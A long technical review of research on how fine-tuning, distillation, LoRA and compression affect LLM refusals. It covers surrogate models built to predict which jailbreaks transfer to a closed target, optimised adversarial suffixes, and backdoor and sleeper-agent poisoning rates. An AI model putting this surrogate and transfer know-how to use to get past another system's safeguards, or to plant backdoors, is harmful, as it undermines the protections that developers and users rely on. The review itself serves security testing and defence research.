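Further training can weaken a base model's own refusals even when all the data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023, and Hsu, Tsai and colleagues found the same in *Safe LoRA* (2024) when they trained a rank-8 adapter on Llama-2-7B-Chat with about 50,000 harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The share of the model's replies to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3.03% to 86.67%. The average harm rating that GPT-4 gave the replies rose only from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so counting refusal phrases probably exaggerates the danger.

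The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on the data and the base model. After training on 1,000 dialogue summaries, the same model failed to refuse 9.70% of requests. Training on Alpaca raised the failure rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only about 3 percentage points.

Harmless data can have this effect because it makes direct answers more probable, and the loss doesn't rise when a refusal disappears, since no training prompt warrants a refusal. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found that prompt format also matters. They trained three small instruction-tuned students with rank-8 adapters on Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions. Half of the loss came from Dolly's answers and half from the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. They formatted the examples as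 plain text for some students and as chat for others, with special markers around the user's and the model's turns. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, that succeeded when sent in chat format.

| Student | Before training | Plain text | Chat format | Chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
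| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The students in the last column trained on Dolly's answers alone. In Qwen, this did as much harm as training with a teacher, and in the other two models it did less. On another test, SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with a teacher and to 53.2% without one.

The researchers also measured each student's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.97 after plain-text training, but 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-format training. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusals are tied to the chat markers and training on harmless examples in the same format overwrites the connection. Plain-text training preserved more refusals but improved the students' ordinary answers less.

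Training on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), plain LoRA on such data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. König and colleagues' student models also stayed nearly as safe as before when their teachers were unaltered, probably because each student began as a copy of its teacher and so had little to learn from the teacher's answers. An analyst should therefore measure refusals before and after training.

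### A surrogate of a medical model

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested a LoRA surrogate built with text-only access. They sent 48,000 questions from four public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they treated as a closed service. They then trained LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 randomly chosen answers for three epochs on one A100, with rank-8 adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices. Their cost estimate of about $12 apparently covers only the queries, since 16 GPU-hours would add $32 at the price assumed earlier.

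They then gave 50 hand-written harmful medical requests to the target, the surrogate and the untuned base model. Llama Guard, a classifier model, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. For a second test, another language model reworded harmful requests into 5,000 prompts.

| Model | Substantive answers, 50 prompts | Unsafe answers, 50 prompts | Unsafe answers, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (target) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
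| LLaMA-3 8B (base) | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Surrogate | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that the surrogate copied Meditron's medical ability but not its safety.

### How far the percentages support the conclusion

The surrogate gave 43 unsafe answers out of 50 (86%), the target gave 33 (66%) and the base model gave 23 (46%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 74 to 93% for the surrogate, 52 to 78% for the target and 33 to 60% for the base model.

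Comparing the models prompt by prompt is more precise. Llama Guard gave the surrogate and target different verdicts on ten prompts. Since the surrogate had exactly ten more unsafe answers in total, its answer must have been the unsafe one on all ten. If each model were equally likely to give the unsafe answer on these prompts, a result this one-sided would occur in about one in 500 experiments. The interval for the 20-point gap, roughly 9 to 31 points, accounts for the choice of prompts but not for Llama Guard's errors.

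In the second test, the surrogate's rate is again higher, but the target and the base barely differ. Many of the test's 5,000 prompts are rewordings of one another, so they provide much less independent information than 5,000 distinct requests would.

Jahan and Sun report that dangerous specialised advice made up 64.4% of the surrogate's unsafe answers and 47.5% of the target's. However, the totals in their breakdown match the numbers of safe answers rather than unsafe ones. Dividing by the number of unsafe answers gives 52% for the surrogate and 50% for the target, so such advice made up only a slightly larger share of the surrogate's failures than of the target's.

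### Whether the target had refusals to lose

Llama Guard classified 33 of the target Meditron's 50 answers to harmful requests as unsafe, more than for the untuned base. A model with a 66% unsafe rate hardly counts as safety-trained. Yet Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 requests, compared with 39 for the base and 47 for the surrogate, so at least 26 of its unsafe answers must also have been counted as refusals. Llama Guard may have flagged the dangerous topic rather than the reply, or the refusal count may have included warnings that came with harmful details. Either Meditron had little safety behaviour to carry over or the surrogate lost nearly all of it. Someone would have to read the 50 answers to find out which.

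Jahan and Sun say that medical models such as Meditron generally go through instruction tuning and training on human feedback. They describe no such training for Meditron-7B, and the paper they cite for it is about medical pretraining. They also don't say whether their LLaMA-3 base was Meta's instruction-tuned version or the version that was only pretrained, which would have had few learned refusals to lose.

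Differences in chat format could explain part of the gap. Jahan and Sun don't report whether each model received prompts in the format it was trained on. In Budathoki and colleagues' tests, leaving out the chat format raised the original LLaMA student's HarmBench rate from 12.2% to 35.4% without any training. That increase is larger than the difference between the surrogate and Meditron.

Training on any medical text might have produced the same result. Surrogates trained on 5,000 and 10,000 of Meditron's answers were unsafe on 76% and 86% of the 50 prompts. One trained on 1,000 answers from a single dataset was unsafe on 68%. These figures are consistent with a model gradually ceasing to refuse as it is trained on direct answers, whoever wrote them. To test this, an analyst could train the same adapter on the datasets' own reference answers, without querying Meditron again. If that surrogate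 were just as unsafe, imitating Meditron would not be the cause.

The evidence that medical ability transferred is also weak. On ordinary prompts, the surrogate's BERTScore against Meditron was 0.416, lower than the untuned base's 0.495. On another measure, based on whole-sentence meaning, the surrogate scored slightly higher than the base, 0.348 compared with 0.320. Jahan and Sun don't report how many medical questions the surrogate answered correctly. In their discussion they give its similarity to Meditron as 0.541, but in their results that figure is its similarity to its own base.

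### Keeping or restoring refusals

An analyst can send the target model prompts that it refuses and train the surrogate on the refusals. A low-rank adapter can learn to refuse. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that adapters trained on refusals made several models safer with negligible loss of general performance. The prompts should also include borderline requests that the target answers, or the surrogate may learn to refuse anything that mentions a dangerous topic. The analyst needs permission to send all of these prompts.

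Without such permission, the analyst can have the untuned base model answer harmful prompts and mix its refusals into the training data. Hsu and colleagues tested a similar method, SafeInstr, which adds ready-made safety examples. Adding 10 safety examples to a training set of 100 harmful ones cut the share of replies without a refusal from 95.76% to 1.21%. Adding 10 to the 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples cut it only from 86.67% to 80%. The number of refusals mixed in should therefore grow with the dataset.

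A third approach constrains the adapter. Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues' own method, subtracts the weights of an open model's pretrained version from those of its chat version. The difference V represents what chat and safety training changed. For each adapted matrix, the software calculates

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

and compares the adapter's change ΔW with CΔW. If the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. This takes no extra data or training, and the analyst needs only the two versions of the surrogate's base, not the target's weights.

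Hsu and colleagues describe this as projecting the adapter onto safety-related directions. But multiplying by C can also make the change much smaller, so some of the benefit may come from nearly switching the adapter off. When they applied the method to every adapted layer of a model trained on harmful data, its scores returned almost exactly to those of the original model.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPLoRA, which measures how far each layer's adapter is from its projection and deletes the ten adapters that deviate most. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse after training on Alpaca.

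| Study | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 86.67% | 6.67% | not tested |
| Ao and colleagues | 25.23% | 7.43% | 4.61% |

Both methods restored most refusals and only slightly lowered the main measure of answer quality. The two plain LoRA results differ by 61 points even though both studies used the same base model and dataset. Ao and colleagues used a lower learning rate, larger batches and adapters on more of the attention matrices, so training settings may matter as much as the choice of remedy.

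The SPLoRA results warrant caution. The method's projection formula, M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, gives the identity matrix whenever the weight difference M is square and invertible. Every distance would then be zero apart from rounding errors, so it is unclear what the ranking of layers measures. One reported harm score, 0.79, is also impossible because the scale starts at 1.

### Why a safer surrogate can be a worse copy

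These studies count fewer harmful answers as a success, but a security analyst wants the surrogate to refuse exactly the requests the target refuses. Suppose a target refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, and a surrogate with a constrained adapter refuses 98, including all 70. The two agree on 72 requests. If a surrogate with a plain adapter refuses only 50, all among the target's 70, it is less safe but agrees with the target on 80.

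In Jahan and Sun's results, the untuned base was much safer than the surrogate, but its Llama Guard verdicts matched Meditron's on only 34 of the 50 prompts, compared with 40 for the surrogate. The surrogate was unsafe on all 33 prompts where Meditron was, while the base was unsafe on only 20 of them. If Llama Guard's verdicts are right, training made the surrogate a better predictor of Meditron's failures, although the surrogate was also unsafe on ten prompts where Meditron was safe.

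Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and mixing the base model's refusals into the training data all move the surrogate back towards its own base, so they help only to the extent that the base and target refuse the same requests. The analyst should check this on held-out prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, and count missed refusals and extra refusals separately.

### Refusals that come from a filter

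Some of the refusals an analyst records may come from a service's filters instead of the target's weights. If a filter blocks a share f of harmful requests and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the analyst sees refusals at a rate of

R = f + (1 − f)r

If a filter blocks 60% of prompts (f) and the model refuses 50% of those that get through (r), the overall refusal rate (R) is 80%. The overall rate is also 80% if the model refuses 80% of prompts with no filter, or if a filter blocks 80% and the model never refuses.

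A surrogate trained on these refusals may predict the service's behaviour well until the company changes the filter. If the company removed the filter, the service's refusal rate would fall to 50%, but the surrogate's would stay at 80%. If the target's refusals came mostly from the filter, a refusal direction that an analyst finds in the surrogate may also have no counterpart in the target model.

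If the analyst drops blocked requests from the training data, the surrogate learns only from requests that passed the filter, and the analyst still doesn't know how the target model would have answered the others. Identical wording across many refusals is only weak evidence that a filter produced them, because a model can also be trained to refuse with a single fixed sentence, as Mansurov and colleagues did with their teacher models.

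Some services mark blocked requests with a separate status code, which the analyst should store with each answer. The analyst can then train a small classifier to imitate the filter and place it in front of the surrogate. For an authorised test, the provider may be able to supply the filter's decisions or switch the filter off. If neither status codes nor the provider's help is available, the analyst should describe any match in refusals as a match with the whole service, including both model and filter.

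## Using the surrogate to predict the target's weaknesses

An input that makes one model fail transfers if it also makes another model fail. In most of the experiments described here, a failure is a harmful answer to a request that the model should have refused. Testing inputs on a surrogate is cheap but often gives the wrong result, so it is used to select inputs for a more reliable test on the target itself.

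### A screening example

In a hypothetical example, an analyst has 1,000 test inputs, and the target would fail on 50 of them. The surrogate fails on 200, so the analyst flags those for checking.

| | Target fails | Target doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fails | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| Surrogate doesn't fail | 15 | 785 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs on which the target fails, here 35/200 or 17.5%. Recall is the share of the target's failures that the surrogate flags, here 35/50 or 70%.

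Sending the 200 flagged inputs to the target finds 35 failures, whereas sending 200 random inputs would find about 10, so a query chosen with the surrogate is about 3.5 times as likely to find a failure. The other 165 flagged inputs don't make the target fail, so an analyst needs to confirm each finding on the target before reporting it.

The overall agreement rate is a poor measure of how useful the screen is. These two models agree on 820 of the 1,000 inputs. A surrogate that never failed would agree with the target on 950 but predict none of the target's 50 failures.

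Precision also depends on how common failures are. If the target failed on only 25 inputs, and the surrogate still flagged 70% of the failures with the same false alarm rate, precision would fall to 9.4%. An analyst who measures precision on unusually difficult inputs should expect it to be lower on ordinary ones.

Recall is harder to measure, because the analyst has to look for failures that the surrogate missed. Suppose the analyst sends 100 of the 800 unflagged inputs to the target and finds two failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.2% to 7%, or roughly 2 to 56 missed failures among the 800, so recall could be between 38% and 95%. Finding no failures with a surrogate is therefore only weak evidence that the target has none.

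Published transfer rates are usually a form of precision, since they give the share of inputs that worked on one model and also worked on another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes transfer between models from transfer between prompts, where text that worked with one request also works with a different request on the same model. An analyst who changes the request and the model together can't tell which change made an input stop working.

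### Small models as a screen

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, used this kind of screen to protect a model from attack. They collected 30,000 prompts that automated searches had produced against three large models, including Llama-3 70B, and gave them to six small published models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The small models had not been trained to imitate the targets.

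Transfer rates varied widely. But when a small model answered each prompt several times, the share of unsafe answers tended to differ between malicious and harmless prompts. The safeguard therefore has small models generate several draft answers before the large model receives the prompt. An existing safety classifier then evaluates the prompt and the drafts together.

Using the drafts reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with a classifier that read only the prompt. Compared with a classifier that waited for the large model's own answer, it reduced misses by an average of 17.38%, with a standard deviation of 44.65%, so the drafts probably did worse than the large model's answer in some combinations of model and attack. For Llama-3 70B, response time was 97.07% lower than when waiting for the model's answer. All three classifiers were 98% accurate on harmless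 prompts.

These results set a demanding baseline for a surrogate trained on the target's answers. They also suggest that an analyst should have the surrogate answer each prompt several times and rank prompts by the share of answers that fail.

### Which models fail on the same inputs

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's refusals. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

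Each model answered every input ten times, for more than two million answers in total. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores the input's strength against that model, and the highest score the input's success.

Scores often differed between answers to the same input. For nearly one input in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and the highest possible score. An analyst should therefore test each finding on the target several times. If an input makes the target fail 10% of the time, one query has a 10% chance of catching the failure, and ten queries have a 65% chance.

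For each of the 380 ordered pairs of source and target among 20 models, Angell and colleagues measured how well an input's strength against the source predicted its success against the target, defined as a score of at least 0.5. Their measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that an input that succeeded against the target was stronger against the source than an input that didn't. AUROC covers every possible threshold for flagging an input, but it doesn't change with the failure rate, so a surrogate with a high AUROC can still have low precision if the target rarely fails.

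They measured the similarity of two models in four steps:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. Record each model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, 80% of the way through its layers.
3. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts whose internal states are closest to its own.
4. Compare the two models' lists of neighbours.

If G is the set of all links from prompts to their neighbours in one model, and G′ is the same set for the other, the similarity is

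m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the lists had three entries instead of 100, and for some prompt one model listed A, B and C while the other listed B, C and D. They would share two of four links, a similarity of 0.5 for that prompt. The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works even when the two models' internal states have different sizes. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from influencing it.

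The more similar two models were, the better an input's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. This relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The data are more limited than the 380 pairs suggest, because Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer, which leaves 190 distinct values, all from the same 20 models. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, so the tighter relationship is based on 15 pairs, and three of those six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Models from one family share much of their training data and safety training, either of which could produce similar internal states and similar failures.

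Calculating this similarity requires the target's internal states, so an analyst with text-only access to a closed target has to measure transfer directly, by trying some of the surrogate's failures on the target.

### Making a surrogate more similar

Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity by training student models on the answers of target models from other families. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B on answers from Gemma-2-27B.

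The researchers trained each student for one epoch on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing such requests. They never sent the target a harmful request to obtain training data.

Similarity between Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two model pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. If two lists of 100 neighbouring prompts share a fraction s of their prompts on average, their similarity is s/(2 − s), so the rise from 0.28 to 0.42 means the average overlap grew from about 44 prompts to 59. Most of the gain came early in training.

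Transfer improved in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues found that inputs that were strong against the student had a higher average success score against the target after training than before, at every strength threshold they tried from 0.5 to 0.9. Inputs optimised on the trained students also transferred better than inputs optimised on the untrained ones.

When the student and target came from the same family, such as Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, training hardly changed their similarity. The researchers suggest that the student's capacity limits how similar it can become, and that related models may already have learned from the same data or from each other. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, most of the resemblance between two Llama models' written answers was also there before extraction. An analyst who already has a closely related base model may therefore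 gain little from training it to imitate the target, at least on this measure.

The training experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of published models because it changed the student while keeping the target fixed. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from imitating that particular target. A student trained on another model's answers to the same 52,000 instructions would be a useful control. The transfer score is closer to precision than to recall, so a student could improve it by failing on fewer inputs while missing more of the target's weaknesses.

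### What this means for low-rank surrogates

Angell and colleagues don't mention LoRA. They used training code released with the Alpaca dataset and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is typical of full fine-tuning, so they probably trained every weight. Their experiment supports using a trained surrogate to predict failures, but it doesn't show that a low-rank adapter would work as well.

The adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. By Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has ample room for 52,000 answers averaging 300 tokens. Whether such an adapter would change the model's internal states in the same way needs a separate test.

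The amount of training is a more obvious difference from a typical low-budget surrogate. With 32 examples per update, the students received about 1,785 updates, while Liu and colleagues' SeqKD surrogates received about 31. Similarity rose early in the pass, so far fewer than 52,000 answers might be enough, but Angell and colleagues didn't test smaller sets.

An analyst with an open-weight target could settle much of this by adding a fully fine-tuned student to the comparison of ranks suggested earlier and measuring internal similarity, precision and recall as well as fidelity.

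The choice of base model and training prompts may matter as much as rank. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies the risk that attacks transfer more easily to a fine-tuned target once its pretrained base is known. Training the surrogate on the target's answers to prompts similar to those under test may also improve transfer, because the surrogate then has to match the target only on such prompts.

### A case of near-zero transfer

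*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. A suffix here is a short string of tokens that an automated search adds to a harmful request to make a model comply. It need not make sense to a reader. Suffixes optimised on three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B) often worked on those models but never on versions of them with a LoRA adapter. Suffixes optimised on the LoRA versions had limited success on the base models in some cases. The paper concludes that transfer between a base model and its LoRA version is close to zero in both directions.

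Du and colleagues trained these rank-8 adapters as a defence. Over 40 passes, the training reshaped the models' responses so that a search for suffixes would either stall or produce suffixes containing recognisable "trap" tokens. The zero shows how well the defence worked against suffixes from the base models. A similar result for adapters trained on ordinary data, or on a target's answers, would count against low-rank surrogates, but this experiment doesn't show how those adapters would behave.

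Another of their results supports this reading. Suffixes optimised on the original LLaMA-3-8B never succeeded against its adapted version. They succeeded 20.75% of the time, on average, against four other open models, though one of the four accounted for more than half of those successes. The adapted version's training to resist these attacks can explain why it resisted best. General resemblance between models can't, because the adapted version is the original's closest relative.

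In their main tests, Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the suffix contains no trap tokens. With the type of search used in the transfer experiment, the defended models gave 91 harmful answers, but all 91 suffixes contained trap tokens, so the reported success rate was zero. This is a reasonable way to score a defence that aims to trace attackers, but a security analyst who wants to know whether the model failed should count all 91. The definition probably had little effect on the results for suffixes from the base models, because nothing in the search on those models favoured trap tokens.

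### How the two results fit together

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Angell and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the training | Imitating another model | Resisting suffix attacks |
| Method | Probably full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Test inputs | A fixed set of rewritten requests, and some optimised inputs | Optimised suffixes |
| Main result | Imitation increased transfer | Suffixes from the base failed on the adapted version |

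The kind of input probably explains some of the difference. A request reworded as a story or role-play relies on abilities that most language models share, so it may work on many of them. An optimised suffix can exploit details of one model's weights, and a small change to those weights may stop the suffix from working. But the kind of input can't explain all of the difference, because imitation also improved the transfer of optimised inputs in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

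The purpose of the training is the more likely cause. Angell and colleagues trained students to behave like the target, while Du and colleagues trained adapters to behave differently from the base model on exactly the inputs they tested. Neither study tested a LoRA adapter trained to imitate a target. A direct comparison would train three rank-8 adapters on the same base model, one on ordinary instructions, one on a target's answers and one on the defence, and test all three with the same inputs.

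Whether an attack transfers also depends on where it acts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on image classifiers could transfer when they changed the images, but found little or no evidence of transfer when they changed a classifier's internal states. A change that has a clear meaning in one model's internal states may have none in another's. An analyst who makes a surrogate fail by altering its internal states still needs to find an input that causes the failure before testing the target.

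### Surrogates built by the target's owner

A target's owner can build a surrogate from the target's own weights, which removes the uncertainty about the base model and fine-tuning. Owners usually do this to make repeated tests cheaper.

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, removed a model's later layers and attached a linear classifier to the remaining ones. They trained the classifier to predict whether the full model would refuse a prompt, including prompts it wrongly refused or complied with. Training took less than a minute and didn't change the layers. They tested the method on Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Granite models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

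The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

The invented surrogate would score 35/(35 + 90), or 0.28. The best truncated models scored above 0.8 on ordinary prompts with only 20% of the layers. They needed more layers on prompts from a dataset the classifier hadn't trained on. Gemma's truncated version reached 0.9 with about 20% of its layers on familiar prompts, but needed about 50% on the unfamiliar dataset.

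On inputs optimised to make the full model fail, agreement became stable only when the truncated model kept at least half of the layers. An owner who chose the truncated model's size using only ordinary prompts would therefore remove too many layers.

Searching for failures with half of Llama 2 took about 350 seconds per input instead of 850, and 14 GB of memory instead of 31 GB. Some of this saving comes from using a classifier's yes-or-no verdict, because the usual search also processes a target answer at every step. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that inputs from the truncated models often transferred to the full ones.

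The truncated model predicts whether the target will refuse, but it can't write answers, so the owner still has to run the full model on each finding to see whether the answer is accurate, harmful or useless. An outside analyst could apply the same method to a surrogate, but the result would approximate the surrogate, which itself only approximates the target.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a pruned copy of the model for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself to make it more resistant. In the version studied, the attacks target the model's internal states. Computing each attack takes several passes through the model, and eight rounds of this account for about two thirds of the training computation.

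They reduced the computation by generating the attacks on a copy of the model with fewer neurons in its feed-forward layers, then applying them to the full model. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its gradient, and kept those with the highest scores. The table shows results for Pythia-1.4B, trained to classify film reviews. Attack success is the share of later attacks that fooled the full model after training, so lower is better.

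| Feed-forward neurons removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons cut the computation per training step to 80.4% of the original, but worsened attack success by 7 percentage points. Removing half made the training almost useless. The choice of neurons mattered just as much, because removing a random quarter led to 95% attack success.

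Attacks on internal states transferred from the pruned copy to the full model, unlike in the image experiments. This is probably because the pruned copy keeps most of the full model's weights, so a given change to an internal state has a similar effect in both. A LoRA surrogate and a target with the same base model are also similar internally, but He and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

The complete method combines the pruned copy with a defence that trains a small low-rank correction to the internal states instead of training all the weights. The next table compares it with standard training of this kind on the film-review task, using gradient-guided suffix attacks.

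| Model | Attack success, standard training | Attack success, cheaper method | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving was 29.6%, and peak memory fell by 56.6 to 73.8%. The loss of robustness depends on the attack as well as the model. With randomly chosen suffixes, attack success on Qwen2.5-3B rose from 6% to 38%. All of these models were classifiers with fixed label sets, so the results don't show how well a pruned copy would find failures in a model that writes free text.

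## How low rank and quantisation can distort a security finding

A surrogate can fail a security test for reasons unrelated to its target. Training only a low-rank adapter may leave out a weakness that the target has or add one that the target lacks. Rounding the base weights to 4 bits may turn some refusals into harmful answers, or the reverse. An analyst can't tell from the test result alone whether a weakness came from the target or from how the surrogate was built.

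### LoRA and poisoned training data

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on tampered training data. Untargeted poisoning corrupts some of the examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels, to make the model worse in general. A backdoor attack adds examples that teach the model to react to a trigger.

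Real training is too complicated to analyse exactly, so they used a simplified model of it based on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

where ∇F(x) is the gradient of the model's output on x with respect to the trainable weights. K measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In an infinitely wide network it stays constant during training, so the starting weights determine it.

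If a layer receives h for one example and h′ for the other, its weights contribute h · h′ to K under full fine-tuning and (Ah) · (Ah′) under LoRA. B doesn't appear because it starts at zero. LoRA therefore compares the two examples only after A has reduced each to r numbers. If the layer has n inputs, LoRA ignores n − r directions at the start of training, or 1,016 for a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 1,024 inputs. The other r directions each have a weight of about nσ², where σ² is the variance of A's random starting values. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), which makes this weight about 1/3, compared with 1 for every direction in full fine-tuning.

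A small example shows why this could matter for security. Suppose a layer takes two numbers as input and outputs one. Ordinary sentences produce the input (1, 0), and sentences with a trigger produce (1, 1). Full fine-tuning can add (0, 1) to the weights, which raises the output by 1 for triggered sentences only. A rank-1 adapter with A fixed at (0.5, 0.5) reduces the two inputs to 0.5 and 1. Whatever B it learns, the output for ordinary sentences changes half as much as the output for triggered ones, so clean training examples work against the backdoor. Wrong labels also do more harm, because an error learned from one input changes the output for the other.

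Liang and colleagues predicted that LoRA would resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffer more from untargeted poisoning. A higher rank or a larger σ² should bring LoRA closer to full fine-tuning on both counts.

They proved that LoRA's kernel is smaller under the usual settings, but the opposite predictions for the two attacks rest on a less formal argument about overlapping gradients. A smaller kernel also partly means slower learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. The matrix A also changes during real training. In the example, it could become (0, 1), and the adapter could then learn the backdoor.

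### What the poisoning experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on BERT-large, using six binary classification tasks. They used rank-8 adapters and repeated every run five times. For untargeted poisoning, they flipped labels at random. For the backdoor, they added a fixed string to some examples and changed the labels of those examples to 1.

LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when labels were wrong, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. The gap was small on film reviews and larger on two tasks about questions. Against the backdoor, LoRA did better by up to 30% on some tasks and about the same on one. It also had higher accuracy under four other backdoor attacks. When the trigger was a style of writing, accuracy was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning. When the trigger was in the instruction, the figures were 53.1% and 51.4%,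 and both models gave almost every input the attacker's label.

Tests at ranks from 4 to 512 showed the predicted trade-off. On film reviews, accuracy after poisoning fell markedly at ranks below 16, while higher ranks made the backdoor more effective. However, the low-rank runs used ten times the learning rate of the high-rank runs. A higher rate lets wrong labels change the model more, which may explain some of the accuracy loss at low rank. It is less likely to explain the weaker backdoor at low rank, because a higher rate should also have made the trigger easier to learn. The variance σ² affected backdoors as predicted but hardly affected untargeted poisoning.

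One experiment used a generative model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, trained on Alpaca with 2% of the examples poisoned. The table shows how often the trigger made the model answer requests it should have refused.

| Backdoor method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% | 84.85% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% | 88.89% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 86.87% | 84.85% |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 99, which suggests that the test set had 99 prompts. The differences would then be six, four and two prompts, too few to rule out chance. Even if the differences are real, the LoRA models still learned all three backdoors well. Liang and colleagues didn't test untargeted poisoning on a generative model.

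### When the target was fully fine-tuned

Some analysts use a surrogate to estimate what would happen if someone poisoned the target's training data. If the developer fully fine-tunes the target, a LoRA surrogate will probably understate the danger from backdoors and overstate the damage from random errors. To defend against backdoors, Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that performs well enough. That is sensible for a developer, but an analyst wants a surrogate with the same weaknesses as the target and may need a higher rank to get one.

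The result may also apply to ordinary copying. In the surrogate's training data, a target's rare behaviour looks much like a backdoor, because both appear as a few unusual prompts with unusual answers. A low-rank adapter may therefore fail to learn the behaviour even when the analyst's prompts triggered it. This is an inference, since Liang and colleagues trained on labelled datasets, not on another model's answers.

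Low rank doesn't suppress every hidden trait. Feng and colleagues' rank-1 students acquired their teacher's preference for cats more strongly than higher-rank students did. A low-rank adapter may learn a preference more easily than a backdoor because a preference can affect every answer in the same way, while a backdoor requires the model to treat triggered prompts differently.

None of this measures how a finished model responds to a jailbreak. A surrogate could resist poisoned training data and still be easy to jailbreak.

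### Compressing the model's own weights

"Low-rank model" can also mean a model whose original weights have been replaced by low-rank approximations. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2026) studied such models in *Decomposed Trust*. They applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to each weight matrix, kept some of its rank-1 pieces and discarded the rest. They compared plain SVD, FWSVD and BASEL, which use different criteria for what to preserve.

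The table compares the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model with versions that kept half of the total size of the pieces. "Accuracy lost" is how many percentage points accuracy falls when someone rewords the inputs to mislead the model.

| Measure | Original | SVD | FWSVD | BASEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, film reviews | 18.8 | 19.6 | 30.2 | 13.5 |
| Accuracy lost, matching questions | 37.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
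| Accuracy lost, sentence inference | 6.8 | −3.2 | 22.9 | 6.4 |
| Private details revealed | 5.7% | 56.6% | 49.2% | 42.4% |
| Correct moral judgements | 52.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
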